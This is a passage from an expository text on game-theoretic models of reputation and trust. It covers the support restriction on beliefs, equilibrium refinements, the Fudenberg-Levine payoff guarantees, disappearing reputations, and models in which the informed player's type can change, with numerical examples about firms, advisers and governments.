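In the last row, an investor who was certain of her adviser's honesty catches him lying, and the restriction requires her to go on believing that he is honest. In the second row, where she still has some doubt, she may move to any level of trust. Modellers who want a definite answer there need a further assumption. Starkov assumes that a surprised observer believes she faces the worst type she has not yet ruled out.

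With three or more types, the restriction also applies to an observer who is only partly convinced. An investor who has ruled out fraud but not laziness may blame a surprise on laziness but never on fraud.

Starkov defends the restriction by arguing that evidence accumulates, so an observer who learns something new still has the evidence that led her to rule out a type. This is convincing if the type could not have produced that evidence, as when a fingerprint excludes a suspect. It is less convincing in the college example, where employers ruled out less able workers only because they did not expect them to choose to enrol. A student who leaves after a week gives employers a reason to question that expectation.

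Osborne and Rubinstein appealed to consistency. In a game of complete information, where everyone knows the others' types from the start, modellers do not let a player begin to doubt those types after a surprising move. A player who becomes certain during a game is in the same position, so by this argument he should not be allowed to change his mind either. The same comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. Milgrom and Roberts traced Selten's chain-store paradox to traders whose confidence no observation could reduce, and someone who finds that confidence implausible is unlikely to want to extend it to players who started with doubts.

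Starkov takes another defence from Ely and Välimäki (2003), who related the restriction to renegotiation. Suppose a firm promises a school-leaver a job once he has a degree, and only able workers accept. When a worker accepts, the firm knows that he is able. Both sides can then gain by cancelling the contract and starting work immediately, since the degree would cost him $50,000 and the firm would learn nothing from it. An employer who stays convinced will always want to renegotiate in this way.

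The restriction also makes models easier to solve, because the analyst can permanently drop a type once the observer has excluded it. Starkov lists more than a dozen papers that use some form of the restriction, beginning with bargaining models by Rubinstein (1985) and by Grossman and Perry (1986).

### How the restriction can leave a game without an equilibrium

The restriction can rule out every equilibrium of a game. Starkov attributes this criticism to Madrigal, Tan and Werlang (1987), in *Support restrictions and sequential equilibria*, and to a later paper by Nöldeke and van Damme. A variation on the college example shows how this can happen.

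Suppose a short course costs a less able worker $10,000 and ends in an exam that able workers always pass and less able workers always fail. Employers see who enrolled and who passed, and then make offers. Able workers enjoy the course enough to take it whatever employers think. Less able workers have to decide whether to enrol.

If less able workers never enrol, employers are certain that every student is able. A failed exam then has probability zero, and the restriction requires employers to keep believing that a student who fails is able, so they pay him $200,000. A less able worker could therefore enrol, fail and end up with $190,000 instead of $100,000, so not enrolling cannot be his best choice.

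If less able workers enrol with any positive probability, a failed exam also has positive probability, so Bayes' rule applies. Employers conclude that a student who fails is less able, and he ends up with $90,000. He would have done better to stay away. Less able workers therefore can neither stay away nor enrol in equilibrium, so the game has no equilibrium that satisfies the restriction.

If employers may change their minds, the difficulty disappears. Less able workers stay away because they know that a failed exam would expose them. Lindley's advice against zero probabilities leads to the same result. If employers believe there is even a one-in-a-million or one-in-a-billion chance that a less able worker has enrolled by mistake, they think a failed exam is possible, and seeing one reduces their trust to zero. The restriction requires them to keep trusting the worker completely only when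 they put that chance at exactly zero.

In *Switching Away From Probability One Beliefs*, Nöldeke and van Damme (1990) used a class of repeated signalling games to argue more broadly against the restriction. They call players who obey it "obstinate", and conclude that it is "rather dubious on a-priori grounds" and generally forces "too much" pooling. They argue that theorists should not dismiss equilibria that violate it, because these may reflect real reputation effects.

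The game in which students can leave at any time illustrates the complaint about pooling. Under the restriction, if only able workers enrolled, a single day in college would permanently prove their ability, so less able workers would enrol too. Complete separation is therefore impossible, although workers may still reveal their types gradually, as Starkov shows. If employers can change their minds about a student who leaves early, the four-year degree separates the types as it did in Spence's model.

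More pooling doesn't necessarily hurt the workers. If half of them are able and nobody studies, everyone earns $150,000. Able workers are just as well off as they would be with a degree, and less able workers are $50,000 better off. The complaint is that the restriction predicts the wrong outcome, because it excludes separation that sensible employers could sustain.

### Threats that depend on absurd beliefs

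Letting observers revise their beliefs freely creates a different problem, because modellers can then sustain almost any outcome. Suppose employers decide that any student who leaves before the end of an *eight*-year degree must be less able. An able worker who finishes has spent $100,000 and earns $200,000, which leaves him no worse off than if he had never enrolled. If he expects to be thought less able without the degree, he has no reason to leave early. The same reasoning applies to a degree of any length between four and eight years.

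This threat is unreasonable when a student leaves after seven years, because employers have no good reason to suspect that he is less able. A less able worker would have spent $175,000 by then, so even the highest wage would leave him with $25,000, less than the $100,000 he could have had without college. In 1987 Kreps and Cho turned this kind of reasoning into a rule called the *intuitive criterion*. Under this rule, an observer who sees a surprising act should give no weight to a type that was sure to lose by it, whatever she concluded, if another type could have gained. When workers choose the length of their course in advance, the criterion rules out every separating degree longer than four years.

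It is less clear what employers should infer about a student who leaves after one year, because either type would gain from being thought able. Under a stricter test, which Nöldeke and van Damme use in their labour-market paper, employers should suspect whichever type would leave for a lower wage. A less able worker who expects $100,000 from staying out of college would leave after a year for anything above $125,000. An able worker who expects $150,000 from finishing would want more than $162,500. Employers should therefore suspect that the leaver is less able. The suspicion that supports a four-year degree thus passes the test, but the one that supports an eight-year degree fails it.

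Firms can use threats against workers as well. In one of Nöldeke and van Damme's examples, able students leave after two years for $150,000, which gives the firm that hires each of them a profit of $50,000. They accept because the firms threaten to offer nothing better until the end of the sixth year, and four more years of study would cost a student the same $50,000 he would gain by waiting. In games of finite length, firms can sustain this collusion by threatening to adopt implausible beliefs about the worker if a rival deviates. The intuitive criterion allows such equilibria, but the stricter test rules them out and leaves the firms with no profit.

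Starkov objects to the unreasonable threats in work by Kaya and Roddie, who showed that types can separate at once in repeated games without the support restriction. He accepts that an observer may need constant reassurance if the informed player's type can change, which is a separate reason to drop the restriction. For fixed types, his objection rules out some changes of mind but does not justify banning all of them, because a test based on motives can reject the unreasonable threats and keep the sensible ones.

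### Deriving beliefs from small mistakes

In another 1982 paper, Kreps and Wilson defined *sequential equilibrium*, which restricts what players may believe after a surprise. Suppose every player occasionally makes a mistake, or *trembles*, so that every possible act has some positive probability. No history is then off-path, so Bayes' rule gives a belief after each one. The beliefs reached in the limit, as the probabilities of mistakes shrink toward zero, are called *consistent*, and a sequential equilibrium requires beliefs of this kind.

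Suppose a student enrols for a four-year degree and leaves after a day. A less able worker breaks even if he enrols and finishes, and loses only $68 if he leaves after a day. For an able worker, leaving that early is a mistake that costs about $50,000. Suppose also that half of all workers are able, and that people make nearly costless mistakes once in a hundred times and $50,000 mistakes once in a million.

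Almost every able worker then enrols, but only one in a hundred less able workers does, so the odds are about 100 to 1 that a new student is able. The chance that a less able worker enrols and then leaves after a day is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in ten thousand. The chance that an able worker does so is one in a million. The odds are therefore 100 to 1 that a student who leaves after a day is less able.

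If a nearly costless mistake has probability ε and the expensive one has probability ε³, then as ε shrinks to 0, the employers' belief that a new student is able approaches 1. After he leaves, they compare ε² with ε³, so their belief that he is able approaches 0. In the limit, a convinced employer changes her mind completely, and her beliefs are consistent in Kreps and Wilson's sense.

Consistency does not require this change of mind. If able students left by mistake as often as less able workers enrolled by mistake, employers would compare ε² with ε and still think that the leaver was able. Kreps and Wilson's definition allows any relative rates of error, so it permits both observers who change their minds and observers who don't. Choosing between them requires a view of which mistakes are more likely, and it seems reasonable to assume that people make mistakes that do them little harm more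 often than ruinous ones.

### Trust of one that a betrayal can still move

It is also possible to describe such beliefs directly, without a sequence of imaginary mistakes. A *conditional probability system* gives the probability of every event on the supposition that any other possible event has occurred, even one with probability zero. The probabilities must satisfy one equation whenever event A is part of B and B is part of C:

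P(A | C) = P(A | B) × P(B | C)

If P(B | C) is positive, dividing the equation by it gives Bayes' rule. If P(B | C) is zero, then P(A | C) is zero too, and the equation holds for any value of P(A | B). An observer can therefore have a definite belief about what B would mean while being certain that B will not happen.

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, represent beliefs by a list of probability distributions in order of priority. They call the first a person's primary theory and the next her secondary theory. If every possibility has positive probability somewhere in the list, she has a well-defined belief after any event. An investor might have these two theories about her adviser and his next report:

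| Adviser and report | Primary theory | Secondary theory |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, true report | 1 | 0 |
| Honest, false report | 0 | 0.1 |
| Opportunistic, true report | 0 | 0.5 |
| Opportunistic, false report | 0 | 0.4 |

Under her primary theory, her trust is exactly 1 and she expects a true report. If she gets one, her trust stays at 1. A false report has probability zero under that theory, so if she gets one, she turns to her secondary theory. There, a false report has a total probability of 0.5, of which 0.1 comes from honest advisers, so her trust falls from 1 to 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. From then on, it can rise or fall by Bayes' rule.

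Mixing the two theories connects this example with trembles. Suppose the investor gives her secondary theory a weight of 0.001 and her primary theory the rest. Her initial trust is then 0.9991. The probability that the adviser is honest and sends a false report is 0.0001, and the probability that the adviser is an opportunist and sends one is 0.0004, so a false report again reduces her trust to 0.2. A weight of one in a million would raise her initial trust closer to 1 but leave the 0.2 unchanged. Blume and colleagues prove that ordered lists of theories and sequences of shrinking mistakes are interchangeable in this sense when the number of possibilities is finite.

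In a sequential equilibrium, players turn to a secondary theory only when events contradict the primary one, whereas the decision-makers Blume and colleagues describe always use it to break ties. Their investor would accept free insurance against false reports, because the policy makes no difference under her primary theory and might pay out under her secondary one. But she would pay nothing for it, because any price makes her worse off under the primary theory, which takes absolute priority. Although she can lose her trust, until then she acts almost exactly like someone whose trust is permanent.

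Blume and colleagues call one possibility *infinitely more likely* than another if it first gets positive probability at an earlier level of the list. Under the support restriction, an investor whose trust is 1 must treat any run of false reports from an honest adviser as infinitely more likely than the same run from an opportunist.

A more moderate investor might stop trusting her adviser after a few lies. Suppose she thinks that an honest adviser gives a false report by mistake with probability ε, that an opportunist always lies, and that she has wrongly ruled out an opportunist with probability ε². After one false report, the odds that the adviser is honest are about ε to ε², so her trust stays at 1 in the limit as ε goes to 0. After two, the odds are about even and her trust falls to about one half. After three, it approaches 0. If ε is 0.001, the odds are about 1000 to 1 after one false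 report and 1 to 1000 after three. Under the support restriction, she would instead excuse every lie.

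## From 1989: what a long record can and cannot prove

The chain-store results of 1982 depend on which doubt the modeller chooses. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 9* that a small chance that the incumbent is committed to giving way, instead of to fighting, changes nothing. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) found a result that holds for almost any mixture of doubts. They worked out how much a patient player could earn by doing the same thing every time, without solving for the equilibrium. To do this, they used a limit on how often a consistent record can surprise the people watching it.

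### Counting the surprises

Suppose a firm serves a new customer in each round. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer simultaneously chooses an expensive or a cheap product. The payoffs come from *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003), and the story about a firm comes from *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026).

| | Customer buys expensive product | Customer buys cheap product |
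|---|---|---|
| High effort | firm 2, customer 3 | firm 0, customer 2 |
| Low effort | firm 3, customer 0 | firm 1, customer 1 |

Low effort always earns the firm 1 more in the current round. A customer prefers the expensive product only if she thinks high effort is more likely than not. In a single round with a firm whose motives she knows, she therefore buys the cheap product, and both sides earn 1. If the firm could commit to high effort, she would buy the expensive product and the firm would earn 2. Economists call the action a player would most like to commit to the *Stackelberg action*.

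Customers see how much effort the firm made in earlier rounds. Their trust that it is a commitment type, which exerts high effort every time, starts at 0.01. Let *h* be the probability that this round's customer gives to high effort, taking both types together. A committed firm is certain to exert it, so Bayes' rule gives

trust after high effort = trust before / *h*

If *h* is one half or less, seeing high effort at least doubles trust. Six doublings raise it from 0.01 to 0.64, and a seventh would raise it to 1.28, which is impossible for a probability. A firm that always exerts high effort will therefore meet at most six customers who buy the cheap product. Other customers may come between them, but trust never falls in the meantime because *h* cannot exceed 1.

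Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives the general version. Along an unbroken record, the number of rounds in which observers give the committed act a probability of *q* or less is at most

ln(prior trust) / ln(*q*)

With a prior of one in a million, the limit for *q* = ½ is still only 19 customers. The limit rises with *q*. With a prior of 0.01, as many as 458 customers might give high effort a probability of 0.99 or less.

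This count guarantees the firm a minimum payoff. As before, δ is the value now of one unit of income next round. In the worst case, the six sceptical customers come first and the firm earns nothing from them, so its average discounted payoff from constant effort is at least 2δ⁶, or 1.88 if δ is 0.99. A normal firm can also choose constant effort, so it must earn at least this much in every Nash equilibrium. As δ approaches 1, the guarantee approaches 2. Without the committed type, there would also be an equilibrium in which the firm earned 1 for ever. The guarantee holds even if customers suspect any number of other commitment types, because the doubling argument uses only the probability of the constant-effort type.

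The guarantee concerns what a normal firm earns. It does not imply that the firm always works hard, because some other pattern of effort might earn it even more. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Reputation Games* (Li and Pei, 2020) characterizes how often a patient player takes each action in equilibrium.

### Expecting the act without learning the type

Customers who see constant effort come to expect it to continue, but they need not come to believe that the firm is committed. In one equilibrium of this game, both committed and normal firms work hard as long as they have never slackened. After a single lapse, customers buy only the cheap product and a normal firm stops trying. A normal firm that slackened would gain 1 at once and lose 1 in every later round, so it keeps working if δ is at least ½.

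Here *h* is 1 in every round, and trust stays at exactly 0.01 however long the record gets. The millionth customer is certain that the firm will work hard, but 99% sure that it is only imitating a committed one. The imitation doesn't matter to her, because her payoff depends only on the firm's effort.

A long record is less reassuring to an observer who cares about the type itself. Wolitzky describes a model by Pei in which diners want to eat at a restaurant only if the cook is both skilled and hardworking. After seeing a long record, they may be convinced that he will keep working hard but not that he is skilled. Pei found that skilled cooks are not generally guaranteed their commitment payoff, although they are in some games where working harder also suggests greater skill.

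Wolitzky explains that the 1989 guarantee also fails when the observer is patient and must plan ahead, even if the informed player is far more patient. Suppose one long-term client replaces the series of customers, and she has always bought the cheap product from a firm that always worked hard. The firm may still intend to turn on her as soon as she buys the expensive one, and the record can't show whether it would, because she has never bought it. Noise that makes every signal possible can restore the guarantee, because the client then sees enough different histories to learn the firm's whole strategy.

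A similar gap appears when players move in turn. Levine and Fudenberg had to modify their result for such games because different strategies can look the same. A banker who refuses every loan learns nothing, so he can keep refusing indefinitely without his trust ever doubling.

### Noisy records

In 1992 Fudenberg and Levine extended the guarantee to observers who see only noisy signals of conduct. Suppose customers no longer see effort but learn whether each product turned out well. High effort produces a good result with probability 0.9 and low effort with probability 0.5. A bad result can lower trust in a firm that has always worked hard, so trust may rise and fall many times.

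A count is still possible on average. A customer buys the cheap product only if she gives a good result a probability of 0.7 or less. At 0.7, a good result multiplies trust by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a bad one multiplies it by 0.1/0.3, or one third. If the firm has in fact worked hard, the average change in the logarithm of trust is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116

The increase is larger if she expected less than 0.7, and in other rounds the average change is never negative. Trust starts at 0.01, so its logarithm can rise by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. The expected number of customers who buy the cheap product is therefore at most 4.6/0.116, or about 40. Wolitzky attributes this method of bounding observers' prediction errors to Gossner (2011), whose proof is shorter than the original.

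With a one-in-a-hundred chance of commitment, a patient firm (δ = 0.999) is sure of an average of at least 1.92. This is more than it could earn if customers knew it was a normal, profit-seeking firm. They would then buy the expensive product only if a bad result cost the firm enough to make effort worthwhile. Slackening saves 1 and raises the probability of a bad result by 0.4, so each bad result must cost the firm at least 1/0.4, or 2.5, in later earnings. Bad results happen one time in ten even when the firm works hard, so this deterrent costs it 0.25 a round on average and limits its average earnings to 1.75.

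### How a normal type uses up its reputation

Cripps and colleagues asked what happens to trust itself in the very long run. They showed that a normal firm in this position always loses it. Their theorem is about an informed player of fixed type who faces a series of short-lived observers, each of whose choices is public. It has these conditions:

- Every signal has positive probability after every act.
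- Signal frequencies eventually distinguish any fixed pattern of conduct from any other.
- Observers have exactly one best response to the committed act.
- The committed act and that response do not form an equilibrium of the single-round game.

If the informed player is normal, trust converges to zero with probability one in every Nash equilibrium. The firm meets all the conditions for this result, because it would rather put in less effort once customers are buying the expensive product.

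The proof works by contradiction. Suppose trust in a normal firm settled at about 0.6. Customers' beliefs could stay there only if the two types produced almost the same results, so customers must expect a normal firm to work hard nearly all the time, say in 99 rounds out of 100. They therefore all buy the expensive product, and the firm knows they will because it sees the same public record. A committed firm produces a bad result with probability 0.1 and a normal one with probability 0.104, so a bad result lowers trust only from 0.60 to 0.59. The firm earns 1 more by slackening today and risks almost nothing. So it will slacken, which contradicts customers' expectation that it would work hard.

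One lapse hardly affects the record, but the firm is tempted again whenever trust has settled, and over time the lapses show up in the frequency of bad results. Trust approaches zero without reaching it, since a committed firm could have had the same bad luck. Cripps and colleagues note that the adviser in Benabou and Laroque's model also reveals his type eventually, but only in the limit, so the public may never be certain of it at any given date.

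A reputation that would fade under noisy observation can last if customers see effort directly. A normal firm's first lapse then reveals that it is not the committed type and ends its profits, so it can go on imitating that type for ever. The exception is a committed type that itself randomizes, for instance by working hard three times in four. Observed effort is then only a noisy sign of the firm's type, and the theorem applies again. A normal firm can also keep a permanent reputation for conduct that suits it anyway, such as low effort.

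Cripps and colleagues prove that behaviour follows beliefs, in that play comes to resemble an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows the firm is normal. In this example, if the firm is patient enough, play starts with a long period close to high effort and expensive purchases. Yet there is an equilibrium in which, with probability arbitrarily close to one, a normal firm and its customers eventually settle permanently on low effort and the cheap product.

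This argument relies on the firm knowing what customers think. In *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson dropped that requirement and considered a single long-lived observer whose beliefs depend partly on things only she has seen. The informed player may then not know when a lapse would do little harm to his reputation. They showed that if her private experience leads her to act as if she is convinced he is committed, he eventually becomes convinced that she has had such an experience. Trust in a normal type therefore disappears too, provided that the committed conduct is not an equilibrium strategy for him in the long run. They also found a rate of disappearance that holds across all equilibria of a given game.

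### Patience against the long run

A normal firm is sure to earn almost 2 and also sure to lose its reputation. These results are consistent because the guaranteed payoff is an average discounted to the first round, while the loss may come very late. With δ = 0.999, all the rounds after the five-thousandth together make up less than 1% of the average. A firm that earned 2 until then and 1 in every later round would still average about 1.99.

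The two theorems also take their limits in a different order. Levine and Fudenberg fix the observer's prior and then make the informed player patient enough for their guarantee to hold, while Cripps and colleagues fix the player's patience and let the number of rounds grow. However patient the player is, the observer's trust eventually becomes too small for the guarantee to help him.

"Eventually" can be a long time. Applying the count of 40 customers to other levels of trust shows that, with δ = 0.999, the guarantee for the noisy game stays above 1 until trust falls below about 10⁻³⁵. While trust is above that level, a normal firm can expect to do better from then on than it would if customers always bought the cheap product.

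The distinction matters most to the observers. An early customer gets high effort from either type of firm, but a late one may get it only from a committed firm. A customer who doesn't know how long the relationship has been running can't tell whether she is early or late. Cripps and colleagues concluded that models of lasting reputations need some way to renew doubt about the firm's type, such as letting the type change.

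### How often observers trust the wrong type

A normal type may gain a lot of the observer's trust by luck before losing it. There is a limit on how often this can happen, because the expected odds on commitment stay at their starting value if the informed player is normal. Cripps and colleagues use this fact to prove that observers never become convinced that a normal type is committed.

The investor and her adviser illustrate why. A correct call doubles the odds that he is honest, and a wrong one divides them by three. If he is really an opportunist, he is right 40% of the time, so the odds change on average by a factor of

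0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × ⅓ = 1

For any evidence, the likelihood ratio averages at most 1 if the adviser is an opportunist. The ratio for each result is P(result | honest) / P(result | opportunistic), and an opportunist produces that result with probability P(result | opportunistic). Multiplying the two gives P(result | honest), and these probabilities sum to 1 over all results. If some results are possible only from honest advisers, the average is below 1.

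Now suppose the investor starts at even odds and stops watching an adviser as soon as her trust reaches 0.99, which is odds of 99 to 1. Let *f* be the fraction of opportunists who ever get that far. They alone contribute at least 99*f* to the average odds among opportunists. That average cannot exceed 1, so *f* is at most 1/99. In general,

P(an untrustworthy type ever reaches the target) ≤ prior odds / target odds

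The limit covers the whole future, so it holds even if the investor checks as often as she likes and acts whenever her trust is high enough. It is looser if she starts with more trust. If she starts at 0.9, an opportunist has at most a one in eleven chance of ever raising her trust to 0.99. Trust of exactly 1 requires infinite odds, so an observer who starts with any doubt, and whose model is right, has zero probability of becoming certain that an untrustworthy adviser is honest.

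This holds even if the investor's prior matches no real frequency, but she does need a correct account of how the opportunist produces evidence, including his strategy. Suppose she still believes that opportunists are right 40% of the time, but her adviser is an opportunist who is right 70% of the time. The logarithm of her odds then rises by an average of 0.7 ln 2 − 0.3 ln 3, or about 0.16, with every call, and her trust in him is certain to approach 1. The same happens with any opportunist who is right more than about 61% of the time, even though honest advisers do much better.

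The limit holds even if she is mistaken about honest advisers, because the calculation works for any probabilities she assigns to them, as long as those probabilities sum to 1. If she expects too much of honest advisers, she may wrongly dismiss them, but she will not trust opportunists more often than the limit allows.

The other assumptions are that the adviser's type never changes and that the investor updates on all the evidence she receives. The limit applies to each adviser separately, so an investor who tries several hundred opportunists may well come to trust one. If opportunists differ, the limit applies only to their average. When one in twenty is an unusually good imitator, those few might reach 0.99 with a probability of up to 20/99, or about 0.2, even though the investor's model is right about opportunists as a group.

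### A slight error about the committed type

A mistake about the committed type may still matter for payoffs. Vong gives the example of a central bank committed to low inflation. A supply disruption briefly raises prices, and the public takes this as evidence against the bank's commitment. In his version of the firm, customers overestimate how often a committed firm gets good results. With the numbers used here, they might think it does so 91% of the time, when high effort really gives 90%. They are right about what high and low effort produce in a normal firm.

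The firm cannot meet this standard, because high effort gives good results 90% of the time, low effort gives them 50% of the time, and any mixture falls in between. Vong's theorem states that if the expected signals lie even slightly outside the attainable range, a patient normal firm can earn no more than it could if customers knew its type. The most the firm could earn would then fall from at least 2 to 1.75.

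Vong first argues that whatever a normal firm does in equilibrium, its results fit customers' model of a normal firm better than their model of a committed one, so trust shrinks exponentially. He then argues that customers come to respond almost as if they knew the firm was normal, which brings back the limit of 1.75.

The claim about trust is convincing, and the same error can harm a committed firm. If customers expect normal firms to work hard in every round, and a firm does so, the log odds they assign to its being committed fall by about 0.0006 a round. Over 10,000 rounds, this divides the odds by about 370, even if the firm is the committed type.

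The claim about payoffs is doubtful, because the counting argument seems to contradict it. Suppose a normal firm works hard in every round. As before, a customer who buys the cheap product must have expected too little, so her round raises the logarithm of trust by almost 0.116 on average. Because of the error, other rounds can now lower it, but by no more than 0.0006 on average. Sceptical customers can therefore keep appearing, but in the long run they can make up only about one in 200 customers, because a larger share would push trust above its maximum of 1. A sufficiently patient firm could then secure a payoff of about 1.99 in any equilibrium, but Vong's theorem implies that the payoff cannot exceed 1.75.

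The problem may be in the last step of Vong's proof. He shows that customers' mistakes about a normal firm are small on average, but trust can become high after a rare, very long run of good results. The prospect of such runs might give the firm incentives it would lack if customers knew its type. Larger errors could still cause the damage he describes. If customers expected good results 95% of the time, the same calculation would guarantee only about 1.64, which is compatible with his limit.

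His second theorem, on errors within the attainable range, is consistent with the counting argument. Suppose the committed type works hard 60% of the time and so gets good results 74% of the time, but customers expect 75%. A normal firm can meet that expectation by working hard 62.5% of the time, and a patient one can earn the payoff from a reputation for doing so, about 2.375 instead of 2.4. Vong also contrasts his model with one by Deb and Ishii (2025), who found that reputation effects can fail when observers don't know how to read the signals, because the same signal may indicate good conduct in one state of the world and bad conduct in another.

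### Seeing the act but not the occasion

Some reputations depend on acting in the right circumstances. A threat to retaliate deters an attacker only if he also expects to be left alone when he doesn't attack. In *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025), observers see the informed player's past actions but not what prompted them.

One of their examples is a defender who faces a series of possible attackers. Each decides whether to attack, and the defender receives a private signal of that decision, which is correct with probability, say, 0.9. She then fights or holds back. Later attackers know how often she has fought, but not what she detected. She wants them to believe she fights only after detecting an attack. But if she fights half the time, they may suspect she fights at random, which would give them no reason to hold off.

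Whether she can build the right reputation depends on when fighting reduces her payoff the least. The table gives two versions of her payoffs, chosen to fit Luo and Wolitzky's conditions.

| Defender's act | No attack detected | Attack detected |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 | 0.7 |
| Fight, version A | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fight, version B | 0.6 | 0 |

Fighting after detecting an attack lowers the defender's payoff by 0.7 in both versions. Fighting without having detected one lowers it by 0.8 in version A and 0.4 in version B. In version A, a normal defender who wants to maintain a certain frequency of fights will fight when she detects attacks, because fighting then lowers her payoff less. Attackers understand this, so they can learn what they need to know from the frequency alone. Luo and Wolitzky call such a strategy *confound-defeating*, since the defender would never choose another strategy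 that looked the same from outside. Given any positive prior that she is committed to fighting only after detecting an attack, a patient defender can secure a payoff of almost 0.9, as much as if she could bind herself to that strategy.

In version B, fighting lowers the defender's payoff less when she has detected nothing. A normal defender who fights at all will therefore do so at least as often then as after an attack, which gives attackers no reason to hold back. As the prior on commitment shrinks, her payoff falls to 0.73, the amount she would get if everyone attacked and she never fought. The 1992 theorem gives the same lower bound of 0.1 for both versions because it allows for any strategy that produces the same frequency of fights.

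The guarantee for version A can also fail if attackers think the defender might be a type that fights at random but just as often as the selective type, because they cannot rule that type out from the record. She can still secure her payoff if they initially consider the selective type sufficiently more likely than the random one.

The same condition applies to a seafood chef whose customers see how carefully he has cooked but not how good each day's catch was. They want to eat there only if he cooks good fish carefully. He can earn a reputation for this if careful cooking is harder for him when the fish is bad. If it is easier for him when the fish is bad, he may end up with no customers.

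Advisers face the same problem when clients see their past recommendations but never learn the facts behind them. If lying carries no penalty, Luo and Wolitzky's theorem doesn't apply, because making a given recommendation is no worse for the adviser in one situation than in another. Luo and Wolitzky show that even a small penalty for lying, if it varies with the facts in the right way, can let a patient adviser build a reputation for many kinds of informative advice.

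## From 2001: when the type itself can change

When the informed player's type is fixed, observers' doubt about it tends to disappear. Under noisy observation, customers eventually learn that a normal firm is normal, and then it has no reputation left to protect. *Sustainability of Reputations* (Pei, 2021) lists several ways theorists have made reputations last. Some models give observers short memories or hide part of the record from them, and others make several long-lived firms compete for the same customers. The most direct way is to let the type change without the observer seeing it. A diner who has a bad meal at a restaurant she has liked for years may then suspect that the chef has left. If the type were fixed, she could only blame bad luck or doubt her earlier opinion.

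### Two forerunners

In *Managerial Incentive Problems*, Holmstrom (1999) used a model dating from 1982 to study a manager whose wage each year equals the output that employers expect from him. At first nobody, including the manager, knows his ability, or type. He works hard because employers treat high output as a sign of ability. They know how hard he will work and allow for it, so he never fools them, but he would look less able if he worked less.

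Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, gives the updating formula. If ability varies between managers as much as luck varies from year to year, an extra $1,000 of output in a manager's first year raises his next wage by $500. In his twentieth year the same extra output raises it by $48, so he works less and less as employers learn what he can do. If his ability drifts, employers never finish learning it. When the yearly change in ability has a tenth of the variance of luck, the raise from an extra $1,000 of output levels off at about $270, and the manager keeps making some effort throughout his career.

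In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, Mailath and Samuelson (2001) gave the informed player private knowledge of his type. A "competent" firm can choose high or low effort, while an "inept" one can choose only low effort. The inept firm is therefore the commitment type, and a competent firm works hard to show that it isn't inept. From time to time, a firm leaves the market and another takes over its name.

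Without this turnover, a competent firm with a long good record would have little reason to keep working hard. Suppose, as before, that high effort gives a good result 90% of the time and low effort 50%, and that customers pay a price equal to the probability of a good result. If types are fixed and competent firms always work hard, a long good record might bring trust to 0.999. A bad result instead of a good one would then lower the next price by less than 0.002, so a competent firm would stop trying. Customers foresee this, so a very good reputation loses its value, which in turn weakens the incentive to build one. According to Wolitzky, with fixed types the firm makes no effort in any equilibrium without randomization.

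Now suppose that 5% of firms change hands each round without customers knowing, and that half the new owners are inept. Even an endless run of good results takes trust no higher than about 0.946, and at that level one bad result instead of a good one lowers the next price by 0.073. If the cost of effort is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which a competent firm always works hard. Its effort is worthwhile because customers fear that it has become inept. There is also an equilibrium in which no firm makes an effort. That would be the only equilibrium if every firm changed hands every round, because customers could learn nothing about the present owner from past results.

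### Phelan's government

Phelan (2006), in *Public trust and government betrayal*, used changing types to study why governments that break their promises do so erratically. His players are a government and a very large number of households. A trustworthy government always taxes output at a fixed rate. An opportunistic one can do the same or confiscate everything. Each period has three steps:

1. The government's type may change, and households do not see this happen. A trustworthy government becomes opportunistic with probability *s*, the switch rate, and an opportunistic one becomes trustworthy with probability *r*, the reverse rate.
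2. Each household decides whether to produce.
3. The government taxes or confiscates, and everyone sees which. It sets a visible tax rate even if nobody has produced anything.

Suppose a household spends $45 to produce goods worth $100 and the ordinary tax rate is 25%. It gains $30 if the government taxes and loses $45 if the government confiscates. Since $45 is 60% of the $75 left after tax, the household breaks even when the probability of ordinary taxation is 0.6. No single household can affect what the government does, so each produces if it thinks that probability is higher than 0.6. Once trust is above 0.6, a household produces even if it expects every opportunist to confiscate.

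Let μ be trust at the moment when households decide, and let *g* be the overall probability they give to ordinary taxation, taking both types together. Updating then happens in two stages. Bayes' rule first gives the probability *x* that the government that has just acted was trustworthy:

*x* = μ/*g* after ordinary taxation, and *x* = 0 after confiscation

Households then allow for a change of type before the next decision:

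next trust = (1 − *s*)*x* + *r*(1 − *x*)

### The ceiling and the floor

Next period's trust is 1 − *s* when *x* is 1, its highest possible value, and *r* when *x* is 0, its lowest. If *s* + *r* is less than 1, trust stays between *r* and 1 − *s* after the first period. With a switch rate of 0.02, no record of good conduct, however long or revealing, can raise trust above 0.98.

This limit follows from the second stage of updating, which moves trust away from 0 and 1 every period, whatever strategies the players use and whichever equilibrium they play. With fixed types, trust that reached 0 or 1 stayed there. Here, a household that is certain yesterday's government was trustworthy can be only 98% sure about today's. The support restriction therefore does not apply to such a model.

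If an observer needs more trust than the ceiling of 1 − *s* before she will act, a good record can never provide it. Phelan excludes this case by assuming that the ceiling is above her threshold, which is 0.6 here, so the switch rate must be below 0.4. Noisy evidence lowers the effective limit further. In the example of firms changing hands, 2.5% of competent firms became inept each round, so the ceiling was 0.975, but even perfect results could raise trust only to 0.946.

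The exact figure of 0.98 also assumes that households know the switch rate. Suppose instead that they think it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.02, and that opportunists always confiscate. A hundred periods of ordinary taxation after the first would make a rate of 0 about 7.5 times as likely as 0.02. Trust could then reach 0.998, but it would stay below 1 after any finite record. Only households that were sure from the start that governments never change could become fully certain of the government they faced.

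Trust also changes when households learn nothing. If both types behave alike, *x* equals μ, and trust drifts toward *r*/(*s* + *r*), the long-run share of time that governments are trustworthy. With *s* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.05, this is 5/7, or about 0.71. If a household's trust started at 0.98 and it then learned nothing, its trust would fall every period.

### Why an opportunist has to randomize

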